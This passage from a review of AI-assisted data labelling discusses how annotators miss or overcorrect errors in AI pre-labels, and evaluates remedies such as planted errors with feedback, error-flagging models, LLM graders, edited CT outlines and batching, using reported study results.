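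For questions that asked people to describe a scene, the auditors rated the unassisted answer as more honest in 47% of cases and the assisted one in 13%. There were only 40 such questions, but the researchers saw that the gap arose because annotators had carried details the model invented into their own answers. Annotators also said that the drafts made writing answers all day less tiring, so a design can make work feel easier while lowering its quality. *MILO* suggests warning banners and pop-ups as a remedy but does not test them.

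### Planted errors with feedback

A project can deliberately mix in wrong pre-labels and tell annotators afterwards which ones they missed. This would alert them to missed errors, which labelling normally doesn't do. If the planted errors break the task's rules, the feedback would also teach those rules. That may matter more than keeping annotators vigilant, because annotators in the emissions experiment caught far fewer rule violations than wrong digits.

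A literature search found no labelling experiment that tested whether feedback on planted errors helps annotators catch more errors. *EduPanel* planted 26 errors among the AI's ratings, but only to measure how many the experts would notice. The experts disagreed with the planted rating in 44% of cases and with an approximately correct one in 10%. Nobody told them which ratings were wrong, so the experiment can't show whether feedback would have raised the 44%.

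The closest evidence comes from visual search, where bursts of frequent targets with feedback led people to miss fewer targets but raise more false alarms. Similar bursts of pre-label errors might lead annotators to reject more correct pre-labels.

Planting errors takes little time. In a batch of 1,000 real items with a 1% error rate, adding 50 items with planted errors increases the work by 5% and raises the share of pre-labels that are wrong to about 6%. The planted errors also let the project estimate undercorrection to within about 14 percentage points, if they are as hard to spot as real ones.

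### A model that checks the annotator

An AI can look for mistakes in the labels people produce instead of proposing labels itself. In *LabelAId*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on Project Sidewalk, a website where people mark obstacles and missing kerb ramps in street images. Their model uses knowledge about pavements and a person's behaviour on the site to infer whether a label is probably wrong. If so, the interface warns the person while they are still working.

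Among 34 newcomers to the site, those who got warnings had 19.2% higher precision and worked just as fast. But precision does not count the obstacles that people overlooked, and a warning about a label can't help with an obstacle that nobody has marked. The participants also labelled from scratch, so the result may not apply to people who check pre-labels. The model outperformed standard methods after fine-tuning on only 50 expert-checked labels.

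The same kind of prediction can guide an auditor. Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023), in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, trained a model to predict which human judgements of search results were wrong. Checking the judgements most likely to be wrong first made auditing 40% more efficient for a music streaming service. Unlike warnings, this adds no work for the annotator, but someone still has to do the audit.

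Meta's third experiment had a language model grade annotators' written answers and explain each grade. Seventeen researchers reviewed its grades for 397 answers and agreed with all four grades for 79.55% of them. The model rated about 90% of the answers "good" on the hardest criterion and more on the others, and the researchers' grades were similar, so even a model that called every answer good would have agreed with them much of the time. The researchers also saw the model's grades before giving their own, which may have biased them toward agreeing.

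The four criteria were completeness, grammar, following instructions and tone. None covers factual accuracy, which the drafts had harmed. The judge and the drafting model were also both from the Llama 3 family, so the judge may well approve details that the drafting model invented. The experiment did not test whether annotators improved after reading the judge's feedback.

### Checking the quality of edited labels

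*Accelerating voxelwise annotation of cross-sectional imaging through AI collaborative labeling* (Dreizin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that a project can run before relying on edited AI labels. A radiologist outlined internal bleeding on 57 CT scans from scratch. In other sessions, at least two weeks apart, the same radiologist corrected outlines that an AI and a medical student had made on the same scans. A second radiologist then graded all the outlines from 1 to 9 without knowing who or what had produced them.

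| Outlines | Radiologist's median time | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, from scratch | 602 s | 7.8 |
| Student's, corrected | 193 s | 7.7 |
| AI's, uncorrected | none | 7.8 |
| AI's, corrected | 69 s | 8.4 |

Corrected AI outlines were significantly better than all the others and took far less time. The corrections helped most where the AI was weakest, raising the average grade for chest bleeding from 7.3 to 8.5. For pelvic bleeding, where the AI had been trained on three times as many patients, the grade was 8.5 before and after correction, although the radiologist still spent about 53 seconds on a typical scan.

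Dreizin and colleagues found that edited AI labels received higher grades than manual ones, which makes it unlikely that the AI lowered quality overall. They argue that this also rules out harmful automation bias. But a radiologist who missed half of the AI's errors could still produce better outlines than by hand, so higher grades don't show that undercorrection is low. The grades also depend on one person's judgement. On a subset of 18 scans, this grader guessed wrongly 12 times whether an outline came from the AI or the radiologist, and once blamed the AI for blood that the radiologist had missed.

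The most time-consuming part of the test was drawing outlines from scratch for comparison, which took the radiologist about 12 hours. Editing saved an average of 11 minutes per scan, so it would take about 65 further scans to recover those hours, not counting the time for grading.

### Labelling similar items together

Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) studied batching, in which the AI groups similar items and one action labels the whole group. For example, an annotator might label ten messages about dropped calls "Network Complaints" at once. An item that doesn't belong may stand out in the group, which could make some errors easier to catch. But an annotator who skims the group can accept several wrong labels with one click. The benefit depends on how well the AI groups the items, and an AI that pre-labels single items accurately may still group them poorly.

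### What the designs leave unmeasured

The table compares four designs with the alternative that each study tested.

| Design and alternative | Task | Undercorrection | Overcorrection | Time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured boxes, against plain ones | Labelling | Not reported | Not reported | 7% less | No significant difference |
| Pre-selected answers with confidence scores, against no AI | Labelling | Not reported | Not reported | 12% less | Not measured |
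| Edited AI outlines, against outlines from scratch | Labelling | Not reported | Not reported | 89% less | Not measured |
| Deciding first, against seeing the AI immediately | Diagnosis | 34% against 38% | 6% against 4% | No clear difference | Slightly higher, not significant |

Only the diagnosis experiment allows a comparison of both error rates. The three labelling studies measured only overall quality, so their results may not hold with a better or worse AI.

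None of these studies compares two of the designs on the same items. Coloured borders and a forced pause might help annotators catch the same errors, in which case colours would be the better choice because they take less time. The box-review task took only about 20 minutes, so it is also unclear whether any benefit lasts through a full working day.

A direct comparison would give groups of annotators the same pre-labels, including the same wrong ones, and change only the design. Each group would need to make about 350 decisions on wrong pre-labels to give the study a good chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in the share that annotators fail to correct. If one pre-label in 20 is wrong, each group would need to make about 7,000 decisions in total, and more if some annotators are much more careful than others.
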